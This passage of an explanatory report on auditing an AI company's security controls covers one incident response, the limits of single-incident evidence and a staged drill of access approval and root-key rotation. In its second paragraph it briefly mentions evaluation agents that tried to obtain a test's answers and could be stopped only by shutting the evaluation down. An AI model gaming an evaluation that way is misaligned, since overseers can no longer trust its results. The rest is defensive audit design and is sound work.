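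Although the evidence is detailed, it covers only one incident. At 95% confidence, one successful response would rule out only failure rates above 95%, as with the single key rotation, and one failed response would rule out only rates below 5%. An auditor might instead count three operations of the control for evaluating security events, because OpenAI's staff evaluated separate alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

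The case also differs from a theft of weights. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, and OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own evaluation. That would not stop an outsider who already had a copy of the model. Both companies have since changed their procedures, so the July response is weaker evidence of how they would respond now.

The 27 June alert came three days before OpenAI's latest Type II period ended. It is not public whether that examination covered the research systems involved. If it did, the decision to let the evaluation continue was an instance of a control operating during the period. The importance of that decision became clear only three weeks after the period ended.

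### An exercise for the hypothetical company

The hypothetical company could hold a two-part exercise in its next examination period. The head of security, one executive and the auditor would know about it in advance. The company should design the exercise and the auditor should observe it, so that the auditor doesn't have to judge its own work.

The first part tests the judgement of the people who approve access. An engineer who often works with the weights asks for a complete copy to investigate a fault, although a log file would be enough. The request arrives on a Friday evening, when one of the usual approvers is away. If both approvers agree, the engineer receives a decoy file of random data, which the company protects with the same access rule as the weights. A week later the engineer submits a well-justified request, so that approvers who refuse everything don't pass the test.

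The second part is an unannounced emergency rotation of the root key. The company picks the start time at random from all the hours in the period, so there is about a 76% chance that it falls outside a 40-hour working week. The person on call receives an alert that a login with permission to use the root key has appeared on a public website. The login is real, but only the organisers have its password.

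The company has to decide whether staff should replace the production key or a key in a copy of the system. A copy is safer, but it may lack a forgotten backup job that would fail in production. Replacing the production key is a better test, provided staff disable the old key instead of deleting it.

| Step | Criterion for a pass |
|---|---|
| Unjustified request | An approver refuses it or limits it to the log file |
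| Justified request | Two people approve it within one working day |
| Alert | The person on call responds within 15 minutes |
| Escalation | Somebody with authority to stop the service joins within 30 minutes |
| Revocation | The exposed login stops working within 60 minutes |
| Scope | Within 4 hours, staff list every key the login could use, and the list matches one the organisers sealed beforehand |
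| Rotation | Within 24 hours, staff replace the keys, re-encrypt the weights and confirm that the old root key no longer works |
| Recovery | Within 24 hours, every kind of serving machine restarts and loads the weights |

The limits are illustrative, but a company can derive its own from how fast a thief could copy its weights. If outgoing data is limited to ten megabytes a second, a thief could take 36 gigabytes in the hour before revocation, less than 4% of a one-terabyte model. In the 5 hours and 34 minutes that OpenAI's responders needed on 19 July, a thief could take about 200 gigabytes at the same rate, a fifth of the model. If the thief could avoid the limit on outgoing data, even one hour might be too long.

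The company should give the auditor the criteria in writing before it draws the start time. Otherwise, it could later count a 70-minute revocation as a success because "about an hour" sounds reasonable. The auditor also needs a list of every exercise the company began. If staff had a 50% chance of passing each time, a company that held three exercises and reported only the best would have an 87.5% chance of showing a pass.

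A pass would support the conclusion that, on that date, the person on call had the necessary permissions, the company knew which keys one login could use, and the serving system could run without the old root key. If the control requires staff to replace the root key after a suspected compromise, the auditor could reasonably record that it operated once, in response to a staged alert, because the staff did suspect a compromise. The broader incident response control would still not have operated.

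The evidence about the approvers would be weaker. Approvers who would accept 30% of unjustified requests would still refuse a single staged one 70% of the time. Three refusals out of three would lower the 95% upper confidence limit on their acceptance rate only to 63%, and staging many more would distort the process, since the company normally receives so few requests. A pass would also not show whether the company would notice a theft, because the organisers supplied the alert.

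A failed drill can be more informative than a successful one. If a login still works after an hour because the only administrator who can disable it is on a flight, the company has found a fault that it can repair the same week. The auditor should report the failed drill as well as any successful repeat, because the fault existed for part of the examination period.

After the exercise, staff may suspect that every strange request is a test. That could make them more careful, or it could lead someone to ignore a real alert. The company should therefore require responders to treat every alert as real until an organiser tells them otherwise. Organisers should do so only after the timed steps are complete or if they have to stop the drill.
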